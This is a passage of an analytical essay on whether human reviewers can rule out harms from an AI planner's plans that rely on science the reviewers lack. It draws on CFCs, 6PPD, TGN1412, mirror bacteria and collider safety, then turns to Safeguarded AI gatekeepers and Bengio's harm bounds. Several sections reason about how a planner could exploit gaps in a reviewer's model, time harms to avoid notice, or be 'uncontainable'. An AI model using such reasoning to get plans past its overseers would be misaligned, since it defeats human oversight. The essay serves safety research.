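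They hadn't considered where the gas would end up. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the consequences in a 1974 paper in *Nature*. Ultraviolet light at that height splits chlorine atoms off the CFCs, and the chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light:

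Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second reaction, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Probably no one could have known in 1930 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer that year, and chemists were studying chlorine's effect on ozone in the laboratory by the mid-1930s. But CFC production was tiny, and nobody could measure traces of the gases in the air.

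By the early 1970s, most of the knowledge needed to assess CFCs existed, but in separate fields. James Lovelock had invented a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs over the Atlantic, and in 1973 he wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. Other researchers were investigating how exhaust from high-flying aircraft and rockets might destroy ozone. Rowland heard about Lovelock's measurements and asked what eventually happens to a gas that nothing seems to destroy. Molina then began looking for the answer.

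Their model also lacked a variable. Scientists who used it expected a gradual loss of ozone. In 1985, researchers from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of their stations had fallen by roughly a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but its processing software had flagged them as possible errors. The missing variable was the surface of particles in icy polar clouds, where reactions convert chlorine from fairly harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns.

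Governments agreed in 1987 to control CFCs through the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had worked out every detail. This was 57 years after Midgley's demonstration but only 13 after the first serious warning.

### The tyre additive 6PPD

Ozone near the ground cracks rubber, so manufacturers add a chemical called 6PPD to tyres. The 6PPD moves to the surface and reacts with the ozone before the rubber does. Safety assessments covered 6PPD itself, including its toxicity to fish and how quickly it breaks down in water. They didn't include tests of what it turns into after reacting with ozone.

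Coho salmon return from the sea to spawn in the Pacific Northwest, but in city streams fish were dying before they could spawn. Edward Kolodziej, an engineer at the University of Washington, told The Scientist that people had been reporting deaths linked to urban runoff since the 1980s, and that much fuller records began in the Seattle area in the 1990s. Researchers investigated low oxygen, disease, metals and pesticides, but none of these explained the deaths.

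Kolodziej's team eventually traced the coho deaths to tyres. The researchers soaked tyre particles in water, separated the mixture into parts and tested each part on young coho. They kept dividing the lethal part until they isolated an unfamiliar compound, C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂. This is 6PPD with two hydrogen atoms removed and two oxygen atoms added, and the team produced it by exposing 6PPD to ozone.

*A ubiquitous tire rubber-derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon* (Tian, 2021) reported up to 19 micrograms per litre of the compound, 6PPD-quinone, in road runoff and affected streams on the American West Coast. The first estimate of the concentration that kills half the fish was 0.8 micrograms per litre, and later measurements with a purer reference sample lowered it considerably. Why the compound kills is still not settled, but *Tire-derived transformation product 6PPD-quinone induces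 mortality and transcriptionally disrupts vascular permeability pathways* suggests that it damages the blood-brain barrier.

Rubber chemists knew that 6PPD reacts with ozone, since that is its purpose, and fish biologists knew that something in urban runoff was killing coho. Neither group knew that the product of that reaction was the poison. A reviewer who had called both would at best have had a reason to run an experiment, and the experiment would have had to use a susceptible species. Zebrafish, a standard laboratory species, and chum salmon, a close relative of coho, both survive concentrations that kill coho.

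The cause has been found, but it is still on the roads. The Encyclopedia of Puget Sound describes a 2026 study in which runoff from spring storms also killed juvenile coho, so the compound may threaten more stages of the fish's life than researchers had thought. Legislators in Washington State have proposed a ban on 6PPD, and tyre companies face lawsuits, but replacing 6PPD may take time.

### Who had the missing knowledge?

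The four cases differ most in how long the harm took to appear and how long it then took to explain.

| Case | Time until people noticed the harm | Time from noticing to explanation | Relevant knowledge that already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | Hours | About a week | Possible fallout from the top of an earlier cloud |
| TGN1412 | About 90 minutes | About four years | Reactions to another antibody that activates T cells |
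| CFCs | About 55 years | Main cause proposed 11 years before the ozone hole; details confirmed a few years after it | None sufficient in 1930; most of it by the early 1970s |
| 6PPD | Decades | More than 30 years | The additive's reaction with ozone |

Castle Bravo is the weakest example of ignorance, because someone inside the project had raised the possibility. CFCs in 1930 are the strongest example. By 1973 CFCs no longer fit this category, because atmospheric chemists could have warned the refrigeration industry if anyone had asked them the right question. A review therefore goes out of date as science advances, even if the product stays the same.

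TGN1412 and 6PPD are intermediate cases. No expert knew the decisive fact for either, but a laboratory could have found it with methods available at the time. The right experiment looks more obvious in hindsight than it did then. Before the TGN1412 trial, nobody had a particular reason to study that type of T cell rather than any of the other differences between monkeys and people.

Asking where the substance goes and what it turns into would have helped with both CFCs and 6PPD. A reviewer can ask these questions without suspecting harm to ozone or salmon. The answers for CFCs would have been incomplete in 1930, but even learning that nobody knew would have been useful for a gas that factories were going to make in large quantities.

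### A warning that came first

Experts sometimes look for a danger before anyone creates it. During the Second World War, physicists calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. More recently, experts have examined the possible dangers of mirror bacteria, which do not exist.

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. According to Think Global Health, a few scientists had wanted to build one out of curiosity, or to make mirror molecules for medicine. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

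The danger had been mentioned before. A 1992 letter to *Science*, quoted in *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop (Smith, 2025), said that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life and urged scientists to consider this before starting. A 2010 article in *WIRED* pointed out that mirror life would have no predators or diseases. But nobody had completed a thorough analysis of whether such an organism could feed itself, infect anything or spread.

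*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) presents the results of a review of those risks and was published with a 300-page technical report. The J. Craig Venter Institute describes the group as 38 authors from nine countries, with experts in immunology, plant disease, ecology, evolution, biosecurity and planetary science. The group also included researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day.

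Their argument needed several of these specialities:

- A natural reason for reassurance is that mirror bacteria would starve, because most food has the wrong handedness. Microbiologists know, however, that common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness at all, and these are available in many natural environments, including inside animals.
- Bacteria regularly get through small breaches in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. Much of that defence depends on recognising molecules by their shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut up for inspection by the immune system and don't reliably trigger antibodies.
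- Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microscopic predators might not be able to eat them. The bacteria might therefore survive and spread outside the body.

An immunologist working alone might have assumed that mirror bacteria would starve, and a microbiologist that the immune system would clear them. Together, the authors could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. They write that most of them were sceptical at first. They recommend that research on mirror molecules continue, but that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence of safety emerges.

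This is strong evidence that earlier proposals had left out something important, but weaker evidence about how bad the outcome would be. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating from mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria. At the National Academies workshop, individual speakers emphasised how uncertain the field is. Some said natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism, or that it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk.

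By July 2026, no research group was known to be trying to build a mirror cell, and experts quoted by Ireland thought it would take another 10 to 30 years. But scientists have already made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material, and separate work on building ordinary cells from scratch could supply other methods. A brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, summarised by United Nations University, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

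The main disagreement now is about where to stop. In GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva science and diplomacy foundation, argues for a few narrow prohibitions instead of rules meant to anticipate every danger. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to explain a risk that is still hypothetical.

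If the warning succeeds, no one will ever find out whether it was correct. Prevented disasters are therefore much harder to count than accidents.

### How often does review miss something?

People remember the TGN1412 trial and forget the many first-in-human trials in which nobody was badly hurt. We can't judge how reliable review is from a list of disasters, because the list leaves out the approvals that went well.

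Approved drugs give a better denominator because regulators track them for years. A 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues covered all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), 32% of them had at least one new safety event during a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label), 59 public safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

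This rate is high for one of the world's most demanding review systems. But only about 1.4% of the drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons. For most of the others, the drug stayed on sale and the FDA changed what doctors and patients knew about it.

Many of the 123 events probably involved harms that reviewers knew to look for but that the trials were too small to detect, so the 32% also isn't the share of drugs with a missing variable. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 2,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 61% chance of producing no cases, even if the investigators test everyone's liver. The figures don't separate harms missed this way from effects that nobody had thought of.

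The figure could also be too low. It includes only harms that someone noticed, linked to the drug and persuaded the FDA to act on. It would miss a drug that slightly raised the rate of a common illness, just as people missed the cause of the salmon deaths for decades. It also excludes drugs like TGN1412 that were never approved, and harms outside the patient, such as pollution.

A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (January 2026), appears to show a worse record. It covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2020 on a faster track that accepts earlier evidence of benefit. Of these, 36 (69%) had at least one safety action, after a median delay of 2.2 years.

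Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The newer study includes ordinary new warnings on the label, which affected 33 of the drugs. Six drugs had new boxed warnings, four had safety communications and two were withdrawn for safety reasons. These three groups may overlap, so they contain at most 12 drugs, or 23%. That is below Downing's 32%, though the newer drugs may have been on the market for less time. The two studies therefore don't show that review has got worse.

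### If the planner had been looking for the gap

Nobody in the four accidents set out to exploit the reviewers' ignorance. TeGenero wanted a safe drug, and it went out of business after the trial. Tyre makers had no reason to prefer an additive that killed salmon. The cases might therefore seem to be weak evidence about plans that a search has selected for their effects.

But the harm still came partly from what people had selected for. Midgley's team chose CFCs for their stability, which also lets them reach the ozone layer. Manufacturers chose 6PPD because it reacts with ozone, and that reaction makes the poison. TGN1412 was promising because it could activate T cells by itself, and that ability also made it dangerous. Castle Bravo partly fits this pattern. The scientists placed the bomb on a reef instead of a barge to get better measurements, and the reef supplied much of the coarse debris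 that fell on the islands.

In each case, the feature that made the plan attractive also caused or worsened the harm. This is the condition that made selection dangerous in the earlier calculation. Four cases chosen because they are famous can't show how common this is, but they show that it can happen without bad intentions.

A planner that knew about the gap and wanted to exploit it could cause much more harm. The 32% figure comes from developers who mostly lose money when a drug turns out to be harmful, so it is a poor guide to a planner that gains from the harm. Such a planner could also choose when the harm appeared. Doctors connected TGN1412 with its effects the same day because six people collapsed in one ward. The salmon deaths were spread over many streams and years, and explaining them took more than three decades even though nobody was hiding the cause.

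Greater knowledge could equally have prevented these accidents. A planner that understood the stratosphere in 1930 and wanted to avoid harm would have told Midgley to look for a less stable gas. The reviewers would have needed to take the warning seriously even though they could check little of the chemistry and every test they knew how to run showed that CFCs were safe.

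## When can a coarse model rule out harm from science it lacks?

A reviewer who can't forecast what a plan will do may still know what it can't do. For a situation ω with coarse version r(ω), a safety verdict doesn't need an exact forecast of the harm h(ω). It needs only a ceiling, B, that the harm can't exceed whatever the omitted details are:

h(ω) ≤ B(r(ω)), for every possible ω

If the ceiling is low enough, the reviewer can approve the plan without knowing the mechanism.

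### Limits that hold whatever the mechanism

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, gives music as an example. Someone who knows nothing about music can be confident that it won't damage their hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels. This holds even if the composer knows far more about harmony than the listener, because that knowledge can't make a quiet piece harmful to hearing.

Conservation laws give similar limits. A battery that stores 50 watt-hours can warm a litre of water by at most 43°C, whatever the heater's design, unless the heater draws energy from somewhere else. A factory that takes in ten kilograms of mercury can't release eleven, because chemical reactions can't make mercury from other elements. They rearrange the outer electrons of atoms and leave the nuclei unchanged. For the same reason, chemistry can't turn lead into gold. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold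 nucleus has 79, and removing three takes millions of electronvolts, while a chemical reaction supplies only a few per atom.

These limits are strong, but a ceiling on some quantity protects people only from harms that need a lot of it. A recording played at 60 decibels can't deafen people, but it can persuade them to hand over their passwords. Ten kilograms of mercury is far more dangerous in some compounds than in others. The grapefruit menu obeys every conservation law and still harms the father.

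### Small causes with large effects

Limits on energy most often fail to rule out harm because the plan's own energy can trigger a much larger release. A match, which releases about a kilojoule, is harmless in a stone courtyard but can burn down a dry forest. The reviewer has to count all the energy the plan could release, including energy stored in its surroundings.

An experiment's low total energy doesn't prove that it is safe. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the energy of two protons colliding in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, to that of two colliding mosquitoes, but the collider concentrates the energy in a tiny volume. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, point out that if total energy were the right measure, hitting a baseball would be a far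 more dangerous experiment.

A catalyst causes a reaction without being used up, so a small amount can do a lot of damage, as chlorine does in the ozone layer. Ellis and colleagues discuss a hypothetical particle, the magnetic monopole, that in some theories could break up one proton after another, releasing energy each time. An earlier CERN study had calculated that a monopole light enough for the LHC to make would destroy only a microgram of matter before leaving the Earth. That calculation relied on the physics of monopoles, because the collision's energy alone couldn't limit the damage.

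Living things can also exceed limits based on the starting quantity, because they reproduce. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it divided every 20 minutes and never ran out of food, its descendants would weigh a kilogram after 50 doublings, or about 17 hours. Conservation of mass still applies, but the limit now depends on the available food.

A limit based on conservation of energy can also fail, even though the law is correct, if the list of energy sources is incomplete. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) attributes the error to radioactive heating, which nobody then knew about. Geophysicists have since argued that the slow movement of rock inside the Earth mattered more. The Sun is a clearer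 example. Nobody knew about nuclear fusion, so Kelvin thought the Sun shone by shrinking under its own gravity, which could have lasted only tens of millions of years.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction around the world. Three of the project's scientists, including Edward Teller, wrote up the calculations in 1946. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion: "The energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions."

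The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The scientists could calculate the loss fairly well. The gain was harder to calculate because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

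They dealt with this by assuming the worst. In their most pessimistic calculation, nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch, and each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, all of which heated the air nearby. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

Just above a temperature of 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees), the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature. That would require completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material. In a volume that large, radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more of the electrons' energy.

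A reviewer can allow for an unknown reaction rate by making pessimistic assumptions, but this doesn't help with a reaction that nobody has listed. The scientists considered hydrogen nuclei as well as nitrogen, because a bomb over the sea would throw up steam, and they considered further reactions set off by the products of the first. They still left open a remote possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They also warned that a reaction which died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the whole world.

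In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked what it would take to ignite a planet. They found that an ocean could ignite if it contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as Earth's oceans and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in it. This is more reassuring than a safety factor of 1.6 because it shows how different the world would have to be for an ocean to ignite.

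### Experiments that nature has already run

Particle colliders raised similar fears. Some people worried that a collision might make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Others worried about vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop to a lower energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light.

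The LHC's defenders answered that nature had already run the experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth all the time. One with an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts collides with a proton in the atmosphere at least as violently as two protons do in the LHC. Ellis and colleagues estimate how many have arrived:

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per cm² per second × 5 × 10¹⁸ cm² × 4.5 billion years ≈ 3 × 10²²

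The LHC's two largest detectors were expected to see about 10¹⁷ collisions each. Cosmic rays have already put the Earth through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has been through about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹.

If each programme had a 3 in 100,000 chance of destroying the planet, the Earth would still have about a 5% chance of surviving 100,000 of them. Its survival alone would therefore be weak evidence of safety when the possible harm is this serious. Counting the stars as well puts a much tighter limit on the risk.

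The cosmic-ray argument depends less on theory than the one about the atmosphere, for which scientists in 1946 had to list the possible reactions and put a limit on each. The cosmic-ray argument covers any dangerous process that such collisions would set off, even one no physicist has imagined, so it is about the best protection a reviewer can have against a missing variable.

The cosmic-ray argument works only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on, so a heavy new particle, such as a microscopic black hole, could be almost at rest afterwards. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so a particle it creates keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth. Ellis and colleagues reply that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth anyway. A neutral one might not, but white dwarfs and neutron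 stars are dense enough to stop it. If such black holes were dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long before the stars reached the ages that astronomers observe.

This reply needs some theory to calculate how a black hole slows down and grows inside a star. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that the detailed argument depended on eight white dwarfs. It adds that CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on black holes evaporating, an effect that almost all physicists expected but none had observed. The 2008 report relied mainly on cosmic rays, so the case came to depend less on untested theory.

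The comparison was harder for strangelets at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays had struck iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times without converting the Moon into strange matter. But these collisions involved iron rather than gold, and a fast strangelet might break up before it could do any harm. The limit would therefore not apply if only gold collisions made strangelets, and only slow ones. Jaffe and colleagues thought this far-fetched, and wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They relied mainly on theoretical reasons why dangerous strangelets were unlikely to exist. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found more assumptions under which the cosmic-ray limits would fail, but accepted that these did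 not undermine the theoretical arguments.

Our own survival is also biased evidence about how often catastrophes happen, as Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) explains. Even if most planets were destroyed, everyone able to ask the question would live on one that had survived. White dwarfs largely avoid this problem, because people could survive the destruction of a distant star and see that it had gone. The problem remains for vacuum decay, which nobody would survive to observe. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to put an upper limit on the rate of such catastrophes using the Earth's relatively late formation, since frequent catastrophes would make late observers rare. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that their calculation contains a fundamental error and that the Earth's age provides no information about the rate.

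For plan review, a more important weakness is that natural trials are random. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that about a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons, with the right energy, could set off vacuum decay if current theory is right about the vacuum. Random collisions almost never produce that arrangement, so cosmic rays are safe, but Strumia speculates that a very advanced collider could produce it deliberately. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey of physicists on whether an arbitrarily advanced civilisation could do this, and treats the question as open. No one could build such a machine today, but the example shows that even 10³¹ natural trials may not include the arrangement a planner would look for.

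### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Safety arguments sometimes end in extremely small numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues object that a figure like this is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

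P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The total risk is about 10,000 times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of error, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

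An error rate of one in a thousand is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. One influential argument about strangelets at RHIC had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, far larger than the calculated risk of two in a billion per year. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the bias in the evidence from survival.

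Ord and colleagues made a mistake in their main example of a flawed model. They used the lithium-7 explanation of Castle Bravo, which Bates and Chadwick have since called false. The mistake doesn't affect the formula, and if anything it supports the point that careful people make errors.

The least certain number is P(X | not A), because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. In their illustration, Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, which gives a total of about one in a million. If P(X | not A) were one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion. The formula shows that the stated risk is too low to take at face value, but it can't be used to calculate the true risk.

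This reasoning also doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Independent arguments can also reduce the risk. The LHC's defenders had several: black holes should evaporate; if they didn't, they should keep their electric charge and stop inside the Earth; and if they were stable and neutral, they would have destroyed dense stars. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. The LHC arguments share some physics, so they reduce the risk by less than that.

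Harm is harder to rule out when a search has selected the plan, because the search may find exactly the plan for which the argument fails. The argument is then more likely to be wrong, and an error is more likely to lead to harm, than the record of ordinary arguments suggests.

### Can known laws contain a clever planner?

These limits bear on whether any agent could be strongly uncontainable in the physical world, meaning that people would not expect its strategies to work even after seeing them.

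Two arguments suggest that we may not know all the laws that matter. First, some domains are rich and poorly explored. Human psychology is the usual example, because it is complicated and people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. Second, people in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth but could not have anticipated twentieth-century technology. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know every law that matters.

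The main reason to doubt that new science could allow what known laws forbid is that we have tested many of those laws with great precision. Chemists have failed to make gold, and we also know why chemistry can't do it, so a more intelligent chemist would fail too. The apparent absence of alien visitors is weaker evidence. It would be even harder to explain if physics allowed travel faster than light.

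The historical argument is somewhat weaker now. A tenth-century scholar didn't know the laws governing gases and electricity at ordinary temperatures. Physicists now know the laws for ordinary matter very well, and any deeper theory would have to match them wherever experiments have tested them. New fundamental physics would most likely appear under extreme conditions, which are expensive to create and hard to hide.

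But knowing the laws of physics doesn't tell a reviewer what a particular arrangement of matter will do. The antibody that injured six volunteers and the tyre additive that killed salmon both obeyed those laws. Well-tested laws are therefore good evidence against perpetual motion but much weaker evidence against an unexpected poison, and a planner working in biology could be impossible to contain even if physics were complete.

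### Checking plans against a formal model of the world

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out a programme for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme aims to get guarantees about such arrangements by writing down much more of the relevant science. It is based on the scientific sufficiency hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model of the world can be accurate enough for this purpose while people still understand it.

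The central component is a "gatekeeper". AI systems of roughly human ability help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and people audit every change. The experts also write a safety specification. It might require, for example, that the chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing stay below one in 10,000. Another AI, which may be much more capable, then searches for a proof that a proposed control system meets the specification. A simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

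Ordinary tests try an AI on a finite list of situations. The gatekeeper would instead require a guarantee for every situation C in a family I, which can be infinite:

for every C in I, P(harm | C) ≤ p

davidad also wants to use a set of models instead of a single one, because people often can't put a sensible probability on which model is right. The diet plan shows the difference. Suppose the daughter has one model in which grapefruit juice leaves her father's risk of muscle damage at 0.5% and another in which it raises the risk to 50%. If she gives the second model a weight of 1%, her average risk is about 1%, and she might approve the menu. If she requires the menu to be safe in every model, she has to use the 50% figure and reject it.

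A commenter's summary of the plan describes the hope that for any dangerous scheme, at least one model in the set will show the danger. This is a strong requirement. If none of the daughter's models includes the enzyme, they can all give 0.5%, and a proof that covers all of them will be valid but useless for ruling out harm from the enzyme.

She could add a very cautious model in which any food her father hasn't already eaten safely with the drug might hurt him. If she refused every food whose harm she couldn't rule out, she would refuse the grapefruit even though the model doesn't mention enzymes, but she would also refuse almost every new food. Similarly, an AI trained under such a rule would learn to propose simple plans that are easy to verify, and nobody knows how much useful work such plans could do.

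davidad's design does have one advantage over the usual arrangement. The planner would search for plans using the same model that people have audited, and davidad would throw away any learned knowledge of the world that people can't understand. Such a planner couldn't deliberately exploit the enzyme, because it wouldn't know about it. It could still do so by accident, just as searches inside simulators exploit whatever the simulators get wrong.

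davidad argues that few exploitable holes remain in known physics, because existing data mostly don't settle the open questions. Even a very intelligent system couldn't work out the answers without new experiments. This is a reasonable argument about fundamental laws. It is less convincing for chemistry and biology, where existing data may well contain effects that nobody has noticed.

davidad suggested that the model needed to cover only quantum chemistry and everything above it, and thought that building it might cost less than the LHC. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulations replied that the field is nowhere near such a model. Simulating a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processors, and simulations still can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor.

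A coarse model can rule out harm when a safety proof needs only an upper limit, as is often the case. An engineer can put an upper limit on the pressure in a vessel from the total energy of its contents, without predicting every product of the reaction. This works for explosions, but no similarly simple total limits how poisonous an unknown product is. A planner that can't predict a plan's consequences either may still invent one too strange to check, because it can test the plan instead of simulating it, as GPT-5 did with its protein recipes.

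davidad also expected that if one of the plan's hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems likely if the model is too expensive to build or the proofs too hard to find. It is doubtful if the finished model lacks a variable, because every proof would still go through.

### The programme's change of focus

The programme has since moved away from the plan to make a gatekeeper the standard for powerful AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI systems had improved faster than expected, so funding a team to train specialised ones for this work no longer made sense. ARIA stopped the selection of that team and put more effort into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

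ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to the tools, according to Nora Ammann's new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will concentrate first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

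Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because people write the rules that software follows. The thesis cites seL4, a small operating-system core that engineers had mathematically proved correct. It withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including in tests on a crewed helicopter. But software runs on physical chips, which have effects that the program's rules don't cover, and Ammann plans to extend the proofs to models of the hardware.

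Physical systems such as power grids and medical devices are still on the list of possible uses. For scientific models of subjects such as climate and disease, Ammann suggests that it may make sense to verify consistency instead of correctness. A model that doesn't contradict itself can still lack the enzyme. Ammann also acknowledges that as more checking is automated, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

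None of this shows that scientific sufficiency is false. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, without testing the hypothesis at full scale.

### A harm bound that assumes the true theory is on the list

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) instead propose a machine reviewer that, like Bengio's Scientist AI, spreads probability over many theories. It looks for reasonably plausible theories that predict a high risk of harm, and rejects the action if that risk is too high.

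One of their results can be put simply. Let w₀(T) be the weight the reviewer gives theory T at the start, and w(T) its weight after some data. Let T* be the true theory. If T* is on the reviewer's list and generated the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight will never fall below

δ × w₀(T*)

This is because the true theory will rarely generate data that make it look extremely implausible compared with its rivals. The reviewer can therefore use the highest risk predicted by any theory whose weight is at or above this threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is no higher.

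For example, suppose the true theory starts with a weight of one in a thousand and δ is 1%. The threshold is then one in 100,000. The reviewer has to consider every theory with at least that weight, and there can be no more than 100,000 of them.

The bound holds only if the true theory starts with a weight above zero. If no theory on the daughter's list includes the enzyme, the true theory has zero weight, and the bound guarantees nothing. More data won't help if they come only from people who never drank grapefruit juice.

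Bengio and colleagues' reviewer could use a much longer list, such as every theory that a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs. This list would almost certainly include the enzyme. But a theory that takes 100 bits to write down might start with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and the threshold would have to be even lower to include it. Many absurd theories would also pass that threshold, including some in which an ordinary food becomes deadly on a particular date. A reviewer who had to heed them all would approve almost nothing. Also, no computer could calculate all the weights exactly.

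The reviewer also doesn't know the starting weight of the true theory, since that would require knowing which theory is true, so someone has to choose the threshold by judgement. Lowering the threshold makes it less likely to exclude the true theory but lets in more false alarms. If the planner already knows about the enzyme, naming it could make the choice much easier, because the reviewer could then add that theory to the list with a sensible weight.

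## Can the planner be made to disclose what the reviewer would not think to ask?

If the planner already knows about the enzyme, the simplest remedy is to get the planner to mention it. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, asking when a seller will volunteer bad news about a product. In the simplest case, the seller always does, even if no law requires it.

### Why a seller gains nothing by keeping quiet

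Suppose nutrition services sell menus with 2, 4, 6 or 8 grams of salt a day, each equally common. A service can show customers a laboratory report or withhold it, but can't forge it. A customer will pay 100 euros, minus 10 for every gram of salt she expects.

If every service kept quiet, a customer would expect the average of 5 grams and pay 50. But the 2-gram service could get 80 by showing its report, and the 4-gram service could get 60, so both would do so. The customer would then expect 6 or 8 grams from a silent service and pay 30. The 6-gram service could now get 40 by showing its report. That leaves only the 8-gram service, which gains nothing from silence because customers can work out why it is silent.

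Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this result separately in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when data is being withheld, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman holds back is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

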